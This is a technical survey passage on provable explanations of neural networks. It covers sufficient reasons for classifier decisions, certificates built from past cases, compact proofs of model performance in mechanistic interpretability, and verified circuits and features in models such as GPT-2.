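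Nguyen is right that one can safely use a theorem without knowing why it is true. An engineer can likewise rely on a proved speed limit without understanding the network. But an engineer who knows only that the theorem is true will have difficulty when changing the network or using it somewhere the theorem doesn't cover.

### Criteria for a proof about a system

Unification is hard to use as a test, since its verdict is unclear even for the sum. The other accounts can be turned into conditions. A proof that a system obeys a constraint also explains to a particular reader why it does so if:

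1. the proof is valid, and concerns the system that actually runs;
2. it identifies a property of the system on which the constraint depends, and the reader can work out from the proof what would happen if that property were different;
3. whatever puzzled the reader about the behaviour follows from this property, and does not merely emerge from many separate checks;
4. the reader can take in the whole line of argument, leaving to a checker only steps whose conclusions the reader understands.

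The second condition comes from Steiner and Gijsbers, the third from Lange, and the fourth from the debate about surveyability. A checker can help with only the first condition.

The proof that a shielded robot can always stop in time does well on all four, provided the robot behaves like the model. The proof depends on the robot's deceleration, and a reader can use it to predict the effect of worn brakes. If the deceleration fell by half, the highest speed the shield allows half a metre from a person would drop from about 0.9 to about 0.66 metres per second. The argument has three short parts, which an engineer can easily keep in mind.

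A million-case proof from a verification tool may meet the first condition just as well, but it fails the others. Each case ends in a contradiction, and the tree of cases identifies no property that they share. An engineer who changed one weight in the network would have to rerun the tool to learn whether the constraint still held.

Even the stopping proof explains only part of the robot's behaviour. If the robot keeps braking in front of an empty chair, the proof explains the braking but not the sensor's mistake, which puzzles the technician.

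## Explaining one decision with a certificate

The technician who watches the robot brake in front of an empty chair wants to know why the sensor's software reported a person. This question is about one decision rather than a rule for all inputs. Some methods answer such questions by proving that a few features of the input were enough to determine the output.

### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions:

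1. The applicant has held the same job for the past five years.
2. The applicant has been in work for the past year.
3. The applicant has savings of at least 5,000 euros.

Ana meets the first two conditions but not the third. Those two guarantee approval whatever her savings, and neither would do so alone. Together they are the *sufficient reason* for the decision.

More formally, let f be the classifier, x the input and S a set of features. S is sufficient if

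for every x′ that agrees with x on all features in S, f(x′) = f(x)

and it is a sufficient reason if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. Researchers first called such sets "PI explanations" and later "abductive explanations", according to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022).

One decision can have several sufficient reasons. Ben meets all three conditions, so any two of them are a sufficient reason. If the bank instead required ten conditions out of twenty, an applicant who met all twenty would have 184,756 sufficient reasons. The same paper points out that the "complete reason", which combines them all, can still be compact. Ben's complete reason is that he meets at least two of the three conditions.

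### Impossible applicants

The definition covers every combination of features, including impossible ones, such as an applicant who has held the same job for five years but has not worked in the past year. A *domain constraint* excludes impossible inputs, in this case by stating that holding the same job for five years implies having worked in the past year. The definition then considers only inputs x′ that satisfy the constraint, and Ana's sufficient reason shrinks to the five-year condition alone.

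Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that every sufficient reason found without the domain constraint contains one that takes it into account. Using the constraint can therefore shorten a reason and never has to lengthen it. This result holds because the method ignores applicants that the constraint rules out. If it counted them as refusals instead, the reasons would be as long as before or longer.

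Gorji and Rubin assume that someone supplies the domain constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extract them from data in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. One such rule is that everyone recorded as a husband is married. Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, the extracted rules were about 99% accurate on new cases. Using them made explanations of why a model reached a decision substantially shorter, but lengthened explanations of what would have changed it. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family. Changing "separated" to "married" would reverse the prediction, but the rules exclude a married man living outside a family, so a realistic change has to alter both facts.

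A reason that relies on such a rule is only as certain as the rule, and it can fail for anyone the rule doesn't fit.

Yu and colleagues also used exact reasoning to check three popular methods that estimate which features matter by sampling. For small neural networks, LIME's explanations were correct 8% of the time, SHAP's 59% and Anchor's 7%. With the extracted rules, these figures rose to 48%, 95% and 70%. The test is rather harsh on LIME and SHAP, which don't claim to find sufficient sets. They give every feature a weight, and Yu and colleagues had to turn those weights into sets.

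### Dropping one feature at a time

A simple algorithm finds a sufficient reason. It starts with all features fixed at their actual values and frees them one at a time, in some order. After freeing each feature, it uses a verification tool to check whether the decision can now change. If the decision cannot change, the feature stays free. If the tool finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again.

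Take Ben, with the domain constraint in force:

- The algorithm frees condition 1. Conditions 2 and 3 still guarantee approval, so condition 1 stays free.
- It frees condition 2. An applicant who met only condition 3 would fail, so it fixes condition 2 again.
- It frees condition 3. An applicant who met only condition 2 would fail, so it fixes condition 3 again.

The algorithm returns conditions 2 and 3. If it had started with condition 2, it would have freed both 2 and 3 and returned condition 1 alone. Both answers are sufficient reasons, because no condition can be dropped from either, but only the second is as small as possible.

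The algorithm needs only one pass through the features, because if freeing a feature allows the decision to change, freeing it will still allow that after others have been freed. But the algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all those that were safe to vary alone. Without the domain constraint, for example, any one of Ben's conditions can vary without changing the decision, but varying any two together can reverse it.

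The algorithm makes n queries for n features, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, whereas finding the smallest possible reason requires a harder optimisation. For neural networks, even a single query can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is easier for networks with a simpler structure, such as neural additive models, which process each feature with a separate small network and add up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries for neural additive models to roughly the logarithm of n.

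*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) uses small language models for the search. The models have 30 turns to query the classifier or test whether a set is sufficient. They need not be trusted, because an exact checker then evaluates the set they choose.

### Hundreds of pixels

Image classifiers have far more features than the loan rule, and the proofs about them are usually weaker. These proofs cover only limited changes to each free pixel, so a pixel outside the reason may still matter if it changes more. The table shows average results for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

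| Study | Network | Permitted change, as share of full range | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small, fully connected | 5% | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small, convolutional | 5% | 114 | 34 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Convolutional, 3 layers | 25% | 255 | 10 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Convolutional, 7 layers | 25% | 457 | 74 minutes |

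*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels together. It uses straight-line bounds, like those in network verification, to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over its rivals. If the lead is at least 10 points, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 4, all three can vary at once. On a deeper network for colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory, while *FAME* freed an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels, with a permitted change of less than 1%. The remaining pixels, about 548, form a valid reason, but nobody has shown that all of them are needed.

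The seven-layer network in the table is among the largest these methods have handled. It has about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLU units, so verification tools often time out on it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows how timeouts affect an explanation, using a small medical classifier with nine features. The tool proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary without changing the prediction, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on 7 and 9. The usual algorithm then returns features 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation, although 7 and 9 may be irrelevant.

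De Palma and colleagues put undecided features in a separate list and let them vary while the algorithm tests the rest, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, this produces counterexamples for features 6, 8 and 9, leaving only 7 undecided. On the seven-layer network, the usual algorithm took about four hours per digit and found no counterexamples, so it could not show that any of the 452 pixels in its reason was needed. The new method found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in its reason. These figures are averages over only three images, but in one digit that De Palma and colleagues show, the pixels with counterexamples trace a recognisable change to the digit, while the full reason is too large to be meaningful.

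### Past cases as a proof

A certificate can also consist of training examples. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, consider a doctor who wants to know why a classifier recommends a treatment for a patient. Their certificate is a small set of past cases that leaves only one possible answer for the new patient.

Suppose two measurements place each patient at a point in the plane, and a straight line separates those who benefit from the treatment (positive) from those who don't (negative). Three patients at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) benefited. A new patient is at (1, 1), inside the triangle they form. Any line with all three corners on its positive side has the whole triangle there, so the new patient must be positive too. Three weights are enough to check this:

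(1, 1) = ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4)

A linear classifier's score for the new patient is the same weighted average of its scores for the other three, and an average of positive numbers is positive.

If each patient has d measurements instead of two, a theorem by Constantin Carathéodory guarantees that any point surrounded by positive examples is surrounded by some d + 1 of them. For 20 measurements, 21 past patients are enough, even if the hospital has records of a million.

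One wrong record could invalidate the triangle. If at most one example is wrong, two triangles with no shared corners are enough, because at least one contains only correct records. In general, b + 1 separate certificates protect against b corrupted examples, or (b + 1)(d + 1) examples in total for linear classifiers. Blum and colleagues prove that a large enough random sample will almost certainly contain a certificate of this size, provided that uncorrupted data could settle the case. They also show that a smaller one is not always possible. A fixed dataset may not contain enough separate certificates, and the best known upper limit on certificate size for linear classifiers is then much higher, roughly (d + b) to a power proportional to b.

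For other kinds of classifier, the certificate's size depends on the *hollow star number*. This is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no classifier of that kind fits, but that one would fit if any single example were removed. In the plane it is 4, as with a triangle that has three positive corners and a negative point inside. If no examples are corrupted, the smallest certificate in the worst case has one example fewer than this number.

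A certificate for one decision can require many records. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty. To prove which one it is from the records of the working components, an engineer needs all 999, since any component without a record could be the faulty one. The rules that mark exactly one component as faulty form a class with a very low VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn, so a class that is easy to learn can still require long proofs.

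Some new cases also need a great deal of data before any certificate exists. Let ε be the smallest share of the population that a rule of the assumed kind must get wrong in order to mislabel the new patient. The number of examples needed is at most about

(b + D·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where D is the VC dimension and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a patient close to the dividing line, ε is tiny and the number is huge.

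The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen class. If the treatment harms a small group of patients in the middle of the triangle, no straight line represents the true rule, and the certificate supports the wrong answer even though every step is valid. A broader class makes this mistake less likely but proofs harder to obtain. If any rule were possible, records of other patients could never determine the answer for the new patient.

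These certificates are sets of training examples that guarantee the correct answer, given the assumptions, regardless of what the model does. They differ from sufficient reasons, which guarantee what the model will decide, even if the decision is wrong.

### Shorter reasons that are probably right

Exact sufficient reasons may be too long for people to take in, as *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) acknowledges. One remedy is to allow a small error. A set S is then good enough if

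Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x), given that x′ agrees with x on S] ≤ ε

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady income unless one of ten fraud warnings applies. The exact reason for an approval has eleven parts: the steady income and the absence of each warning. If each warning independently applies to one applicant in a thousand, the lender approves about 99% of applicants with a steady income. Steady income alone is therefore a much better explanation for most purposes, but it would mislead anyone investigating fraud, because all the exceptions are applicants with warnings.

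*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a fast algorithm that finds approximate reasons using only the model's answers to queries. The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that most stabilises the decision, which amounts to following one path through a decision tree too large to write out. The reasons it returns are short compared with the model's average exact reason, and their length doesn't depend on the total number of features. Its guarantee allows it to fail on a small share of inputs, so earlier results showing that the general problem is intractable don't apply.

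The guarantee assumes yes-or-no features and treats every combination as equally likely. If that were true, each fraud warning would apply to half of all applicants, and only one in 1,024 applicants with a steady income would get the loan. "Probably right" therefore means little unless the population is specified.

Building a reason from larger units can also shorten it. *MiSS* (2026) groups the points of a three-dimensional scan into parts and looks for a small set of parts that probably determines the classification. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) does something similar with concepts inside a vision network. It guarantees that the concepts suffice only if, among other conditions, the chosen layer is linear. It also can't ensure that each concept has a single meaning to a person, because the neurons involved may mix several.

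### Letting the user choose

The right balance between the strength of the guarantee and the level of detail depends on who is asking. *Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) describes a program that lets users choose both. They can ask when a system does something, what it does in a given situation, or in which circumstances certain inputs and outputs occur together. Adding "usually" to a question replaces the formal guarantee with a statistical one, which leaves out cases that are possible in theory but unlikely ever to occur. The answers describe regions of behaviour rather than a single decision.

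For a formal answer, Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes and calculates a range of outputs for each, as in interval bounds. It splits the boxes that might match the question and uses terms from a prepared list, such as "speed low", to describe the ones it keeps. If the user asks for more or less abstraction, it changes settings such as the size of the boxes and tries again.

The first workshop controller drives faster than 0.9 metres per second at distances beyond 2.8 metres. With boxes half a metre wide, this method would give the range as 2.5 to 5 metres, and with boxes 10 centimetres wide, as 2.8 to 5 metres. The wider range includes some distances at which the robot is slower, but neither range leaves out a distance at which it is faster.

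### What a sufficient reason leaves out

One objection is that a sufficient reason identifies what fixed the output but not how the model computed it, or whether the rule is any good. The objection is right about the computation, which is left out by design because Gorji and Rubin treat a classifier purely as a function from inputs to outputs. A bank could count Ana's conditions or look her up in a table of eight cases, and her sufficient reason would be the same. An engineer who wants to repair or modify the model needs an account of its internal mechanism.

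Defenders can reply that applicants rarely ask about the mechanism. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats the necessary and sufficient conditions for a decision as the reasons behind it, and also covers the smallest changes that would have produced a different decision. Ana can use her sufficient reason to see that a drop in her savings would not have changed the decision, and the smallest changes to see what would have.

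The reply works for the loan rule because Ana understands the features, but not for 457 pixels, which a technician can't remember or apply to the next image. Even a short reason omits things an applicant may want to know. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that these guarantees concern only the predicted class, so an applicant who barely passed and one who passed easily could receive the same reason.

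The second part of the objection is weaker, because sufficient reasons can expose a bad rule. In an example from Gorji and Rubin, a company uses a classifier to decide which computer science graduates to interview. One student has taken probability and artificial intelligence, and the sufficient reason for inviting her includes that she has *not* taken logic. If she had also taken logic, the classifier would have rejected her. A manager who saw this reason would probably want to correct the classifier.

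The method can detect discrimination in a similar way. Suppose a university's classifier considers whether applicants come from a rich town. If every sufficient reason for admitting an applicant includes the rich town, then her other features together were not enough, and the classifier would have rejected her if she had come from a poorer one. A single sufficient reason can't establish this, because another might not include the town. Showing that the decision depended on her town doesn't settle whether the university should consider home towns at all.

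### Evidence from users

In 2018, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin tested approximate sufficient reasons, which they called *anchors*, on people. Blanc and colleagues report that anchors were effective in a variety of tasks in these studies, and that the three researchers emphasised how easily people understand anchors and see which cases they cover. This is encouraging for short rules in familiar terms. However, the method that produces anchors doesn't guarantee short ones, and the results may not carry over to exact reasons with hundreds of parts.

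Researchers who compute exact reasons have often measured the size of those reasons instead of how well people understand them. Boumazouza and colleagues treat a smaller reason as strictly better. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and add that shorter explanations are "presumably" easier to interpret. Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos with more than 130 computer-generated conversations rather than with people.

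The presumption could be wrong when a reason is short because of a domain constraint. If Ana knows the bank sets two conditions for a loan, and it tells her it approved hers because she has held the same job for five years, she may wonder what the second condition was. The longer reason, which also mentions that she has been in work for the past year, would answer her question.

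## Proof length as a measure of understanding

Researchers who compute sufficient reasons tend to assume that shorter reasons are easier to understand. A similar idea about whole proofs comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Someone who understands a network should be able to write short proofs of facts about it, so proof length might measure their understanding.

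The workshop robot example makes this plausible. The brute-force proof of its speed limit used thousands of calculations, while the proof that relied on the cancellation beyond 3 metres needed only two cases.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on the simple task of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to do this, each from a different random start. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible lists.

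For each network M, they wanted to prove a statement of the form

accuracy of M ≥ b

This claim permits some failures, unlike the robot's speed limit. A program C reads the weights of the network M and calculates b. A mathematical argument Q shows that C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′ for every network M′ of this type, so C never overestimates the accuracy. The proof consists of Q and a record of running C on M. Since the record is normally much longer than Q, Gross and colleagues use the number of operations in the record as the length of the proof.

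If C always returns zero, the proof is very short, but b is a *vacuous bound*, a guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful. If C runs the network on all 64⁴ lists (about 16.8 million), b is the exact accuracy, but the proof takes roughly 140 trillion operations. Understanding the network should allow a tighter bound than the first proof gives, with fewer operations than the second takes.

The networks turned out to work fairly simply. A transformer's attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller, and the network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. In the list 40, 30, 30, 30, the 40 gets practically all the weight. In 40, 39, 39, 39, it gets only about 53%, so mistakes are probably more likely when the two largest numbers are close. The copying is unreliable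 for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Take the list 17, 40, 5, 23, whose largest number is 40 and last number is 23. Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets this list right if it is right on every list that has the same largest and last numbers and fills the other places with either 17 or 5, but not both. C therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of values each entry can take (here 64).

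The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. For example, instead of calculating the last number's small direct effect on the output for every combination, C finds the worst effect any last number could have and uses that for all of them.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about its structure. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ of them, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 64⁴ lists.

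| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² (4 million) | 2¹² |

Proofs that use more understanding are generally shorter, but they also prove less. The link between understanding and length is only a tendency, since the proof in the last row leaves less unexplained than the one above it but takes more operations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, but they designed all of them, and 100 are variants of the sub-cubic proof. The correlation is therefore suggestive rather than strong evidence.

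### Assuming the worst

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by *ablating* the parts it leaves out. They replace those parts' values with zeros or averages and check whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues say their proofs perform a *pessimal ablation*, which gives the unexplained parts whatever values would do the most damage. If the network would still be right with those values, the explained parts are enough to guarantee the answer.

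Suppose the robot's controller had 30 more units that nobody understood, each able to change the speed by up to 0.01 metres per second in either direction. The understood part never commands more than 1 metre per second. In a pessimal ablation, the engineer assumes that all 30 units increase the speed as much as they can at once, which gives a bound of 1.3, above the limit of 1.2. The 30 effects might mostly cancel, and the robot might never exceed 1.05, but the engineer can't prove that it stays within the limit, despite having explained nearly everything about the controller.

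The assumption can also combine cases that never occur together, as the interval bound did when it put the first controller's speed at up to 2. Suppose one part of a network contributes 5 in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes −5 in case A and 0 in case B, give or take 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1, but adding the lowest value of each gives 0 − 5.1 = −5.1. Moving the second part's average for each case into the first part fixes this. The first part is then 0 in both cases, the second stays within 0.1 of 0, and the bound is −0.1. This "mean+diff trick" raises the accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

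### How small errors add up

No such trick is known for errors with no visible pattern. In the networks that find the largest number, the attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. One pattern in this table, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Reducing the table to this pattern causes only a small error.

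But the table is a product of four matrices, and calculating it in full takes much of the time the proof is meant to save. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately, with a small error each time. Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof's bound was vacuous. They could have found how the errors combine by multiplying the matrices, but this would have made the proof long again.

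They suspect that this problem is common, because there may be no short, understandable reason why random errors in a network don't build up. The worst-case error also grows from layer to layer in a deep network. If each layer could at most double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1 over ten layers, even if real errors stay the same size.

### Clock arithmetic and rearrangements

The networks in the first study had only attention. Most transformers also contain layers of simple units such as ReLUs, which are harder to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied such a layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, which means the count returns to zero at 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what went into this layer and what came out, but had confirmed its function only by trying all 59² inputs.

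The layer turned out to calculate an area. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer, and k a whole multiple of 2π/59. For angles φ from −π to π,

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each of the layer's 512 units contributes roughly one rectangle under the curve on the left side, and together the rectangles approximate the area under it. The network does this for a few values of k.

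The proof uses the same idea as the table of the robot's speeds at 5,001 distances. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. Computing this limit takes time proportional to the number of units, without trying every input. For the main network, the proof shows that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the average size of the area, depending on k, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. The proof doesn't account for the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, because Yip and colleagues found no quick way to calculate this.

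A bound of 70% is a weak guarantee, but it supports the explanation, since an arbitrary set of rectangles would not have given a bound below 100%. The bound doesn't show that the explanation is complete. The signal from the area calculation almost disappears for some pairs of inputs, and a further analysis found that the same units carry a weaker wave of twice the frequency, which compensates for the lost signal.

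Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proof length to choose between rival explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and must predict the result of performing both. One earlier paper proposed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another proposed that each unit sorts rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations, in which the network learns a small set of evenly spaced vectors and each rearrangement permutes them.

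To test an explanation, their program uses it to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network. It then finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 points and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be right too. The proved accuracy is the share of the 14,400 input pairs that pass this test. The explanation need not be trusted, because a false one can lower the proved accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

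Over 100 networks, brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy of 100%. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. This average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did differ from the explanation, for example because some of the expected units were missing. By trying to write a proof, they had learned that they understood only about half of their networks.

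The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% every time, although its claims about individual units are correct. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against one, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may do so too cautiously. Experiments, the usual alternative, can make a false explanation look correct. Wu and colleagues took experiments that had seemed to support the coset explanation and repeated them on a network where it can't be true, and the results again seemed to support it.

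### Crosscoders

In all three studies, people had to write a new proof method for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a general method. It starts from the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A *crosscoder* does this for many layers at once with a single list of features.

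If e(n) is a limit on the crosscoder's error at layer n, the proof uses a rule of the form

e(n) ≤ K · e(n − 1) + t(n)

Here K is the most that the layer can magnify an error, and t(n) is the new error from predicting layer n from the features at layer n − 1. Part of t(n) arises because features interact. If one feature sends 3 to a ReLU and another sends −2, the unit returns ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

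These errors add up and make the bound vacuous for a whole model, though not for a single layer of units. The paper's main contribution is to use the error from the interaction term to measure how strongly two features affect each other. One can also train a crosscoder to keep this term small. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each unit accounted on average for 30% of the total input from features. Penalizing interaction during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before.

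In another test, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit for each input. With the penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without it. Stronger penalties reduced the full set's performance, by half in one layer at the strongest penalty tested there. At that strength, the features are easier to analyse partly because they describe less of what the model does.

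### Estimating instead of assuming the worst

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of bounding the worst case, may get around compounding errors. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of either 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, the errors add up to 1 in size. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. A *heuristic argument* makes this kind of estimate from the structure of the network. People making such an argument presume that quantities are independent unless they have a reason to think otherwise, and revise the estimate when someone finds one.

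The robot's controller shows why the revision is essential. Suppose every distance from 0 to 5 metres is equally likely. If the controller's two units are treated as independent, the robot appears to break its limit of 1.2 about 24% of the time, because the first unit would often be high while the second is low. In fact both units depend on the same distance, and the robot never breaks the limit. The same kind of mistake could also hide a real danger. A heuristic argument is therefore not a proof, and it trades soundness for a more realistic estimate.

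Paul Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether there is a general method for such estimates. One ingredient is the average output of a ReLU, which is easy to calculate. If the input follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many nearly independent inputs, so its total also roughly follows a bell curve. One can therefore repeat the calculation layer by layer without running the network.

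*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a method without sampling can substantially outperform random sampling on these networks (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of layers). Most of the benefit might come from estimating rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a tester would need about a billion samples to see it, while an estimate from the weights might reveal the risk without finding an example. Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that some method based on a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour.

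The 2026 result applies to untrained networks, whose weights are random, so independence is a good assumption. Training creates the kind of dependence that caused the error in the estimate for the robot. So the result is an advance on the estimation problem, but it doesn't yet show that heuristic arguments can replace worst-case bounds for a trained model.

### Proving that an explanation is faithful

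The studies above use an explanation to prove claims about performance. Other studies try to prove that the explanation itself is faithful, which is closer to what someone relying on it needs to know.

One common kind of explanation is a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full network's on some examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the circuit and the full network the same input and use a verification tool to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set amount everywhere in a region around each example. Their algorithm removes parts of the network one at a time and keeps each removal only if the tool can still prove this bound.

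The table compares circuits found by testing examples with circuits found by proof. Circuit size is the number of single units for handwritten digits and the number of image filters for the other tasks.

| Images | Size: tested, proved | Faithful throughout the region: tested, proved | Time: tested, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5, 19.2 | 46.5%, 100% | 0.2 seconds, 50 minutes |
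| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6, 15.8 | 19.2%, 100% | 0.3 seconds, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9, 29.6 | 27.6%, 100% | 0.1 seconds, 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways (TaxiNet) | 5.8, 6.8 | 9.5%, 100% | 0.01 seconds, 3 minutes |

The 100% figures are true by construction, so they are less informative than the findings that most of the tested circuits failed and that a faithful one needed only a few more parts. The constant values outside the circuit also matter. When Hadad and colleagues allowed these values to vary over a range, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with fixed values remained faithful.

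They also show that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. In one of their examples, a circuit has three parts, and removing any one changes its output. Yet two of the parts cancel each other, so removing both changes nothing. Someone checking parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three are needed. This can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. The same property makes a single pass through the features enough to find a sufficient reason. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions that guarantee this property, but even then, an entirely different circuit might be smaller than the one found by checking parts one at a time.

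All these networks are small image classifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which words to draw information from. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated word. In 60 test sentences, one head attended to the earlier occurrence every time and the other did so 36 times.

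Zhang and colleagues then tried to prove that each head keeps attending most to the same word throughout a small region around each sentence's internal representation. They succeeded in 100% of cases for the first head and 1.7% for the second. When they doubled the region's width, they succeeded in 95% and 0% of cases. Most of the difference between the heads is probably real. A failed proof doesn't show that a head is unstable, but for this layer the method's results were generally close to those of a search for counterexamples. For deeper layers, the method uses an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results aren't strict proofs.

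Stability also doesn't imply importance. In a model with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that the more stable of two heads was less useful. It was stable because it hardly responded to the input.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the features that many explanations of language models depend on. These features come from a substitute network, such as a sparse autoencoder, so they describe the model only as well as the substitute matches it. In five families of models, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning often changed which features were most active. Someone who monitors a model through its feature labels could therefore reach different verdicts on two sentences that mean the same thing.

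A substitute that always showed the same features would be stable but wrong. Ladner and Althoff therefore first prove an upper limit on how far the substitute's output can be from what it is meant to reproduce. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, training the substitute with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90% and the average number of active features to 13.9, about a fifth of the earlier number.

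Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features survive rewording. The true number may be higher, since the tool guarantees only a minimum. They attribute the low figure largely to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest rewordings. If they are right, the features change because the model's computation changes, and a more faithful substitute would not make them more stable.

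The guarantee applies to one layer at a time. At each layer, Ladner and Althoff start from a region around internal states they have observed, instead of proving which states the earlier layers can produce. A proof for the whole model would need each layer's outputs to fall within the region assumed for the next, and the regions are still too small, by a factor of about five in the sixth layer. A faithful substitute can also lack a feature for something the model represents, which would then go unnoticed.

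### Is a short proof easier to understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that compact proofs are a promising way to judge explanations of networks. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, unification (accounting for many facts together) and fruitfulness (success in cases that were not available when someone devised the explanation). Another is being *hard to vary*. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

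log(probability of the observations according to E) − complexity of E

An explanation fails this test if it has spare parts that can be adjusted to fit any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that sparse autoencoders often fail it, because researchers can add more features without a clear reason. Compact proofs do better, because a pessimal ablation penalizes an explanation for whatever it leaves open. The test resembles Steiner's demand that an explanatory proof show what the result depends on. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so this assessment is not independent.

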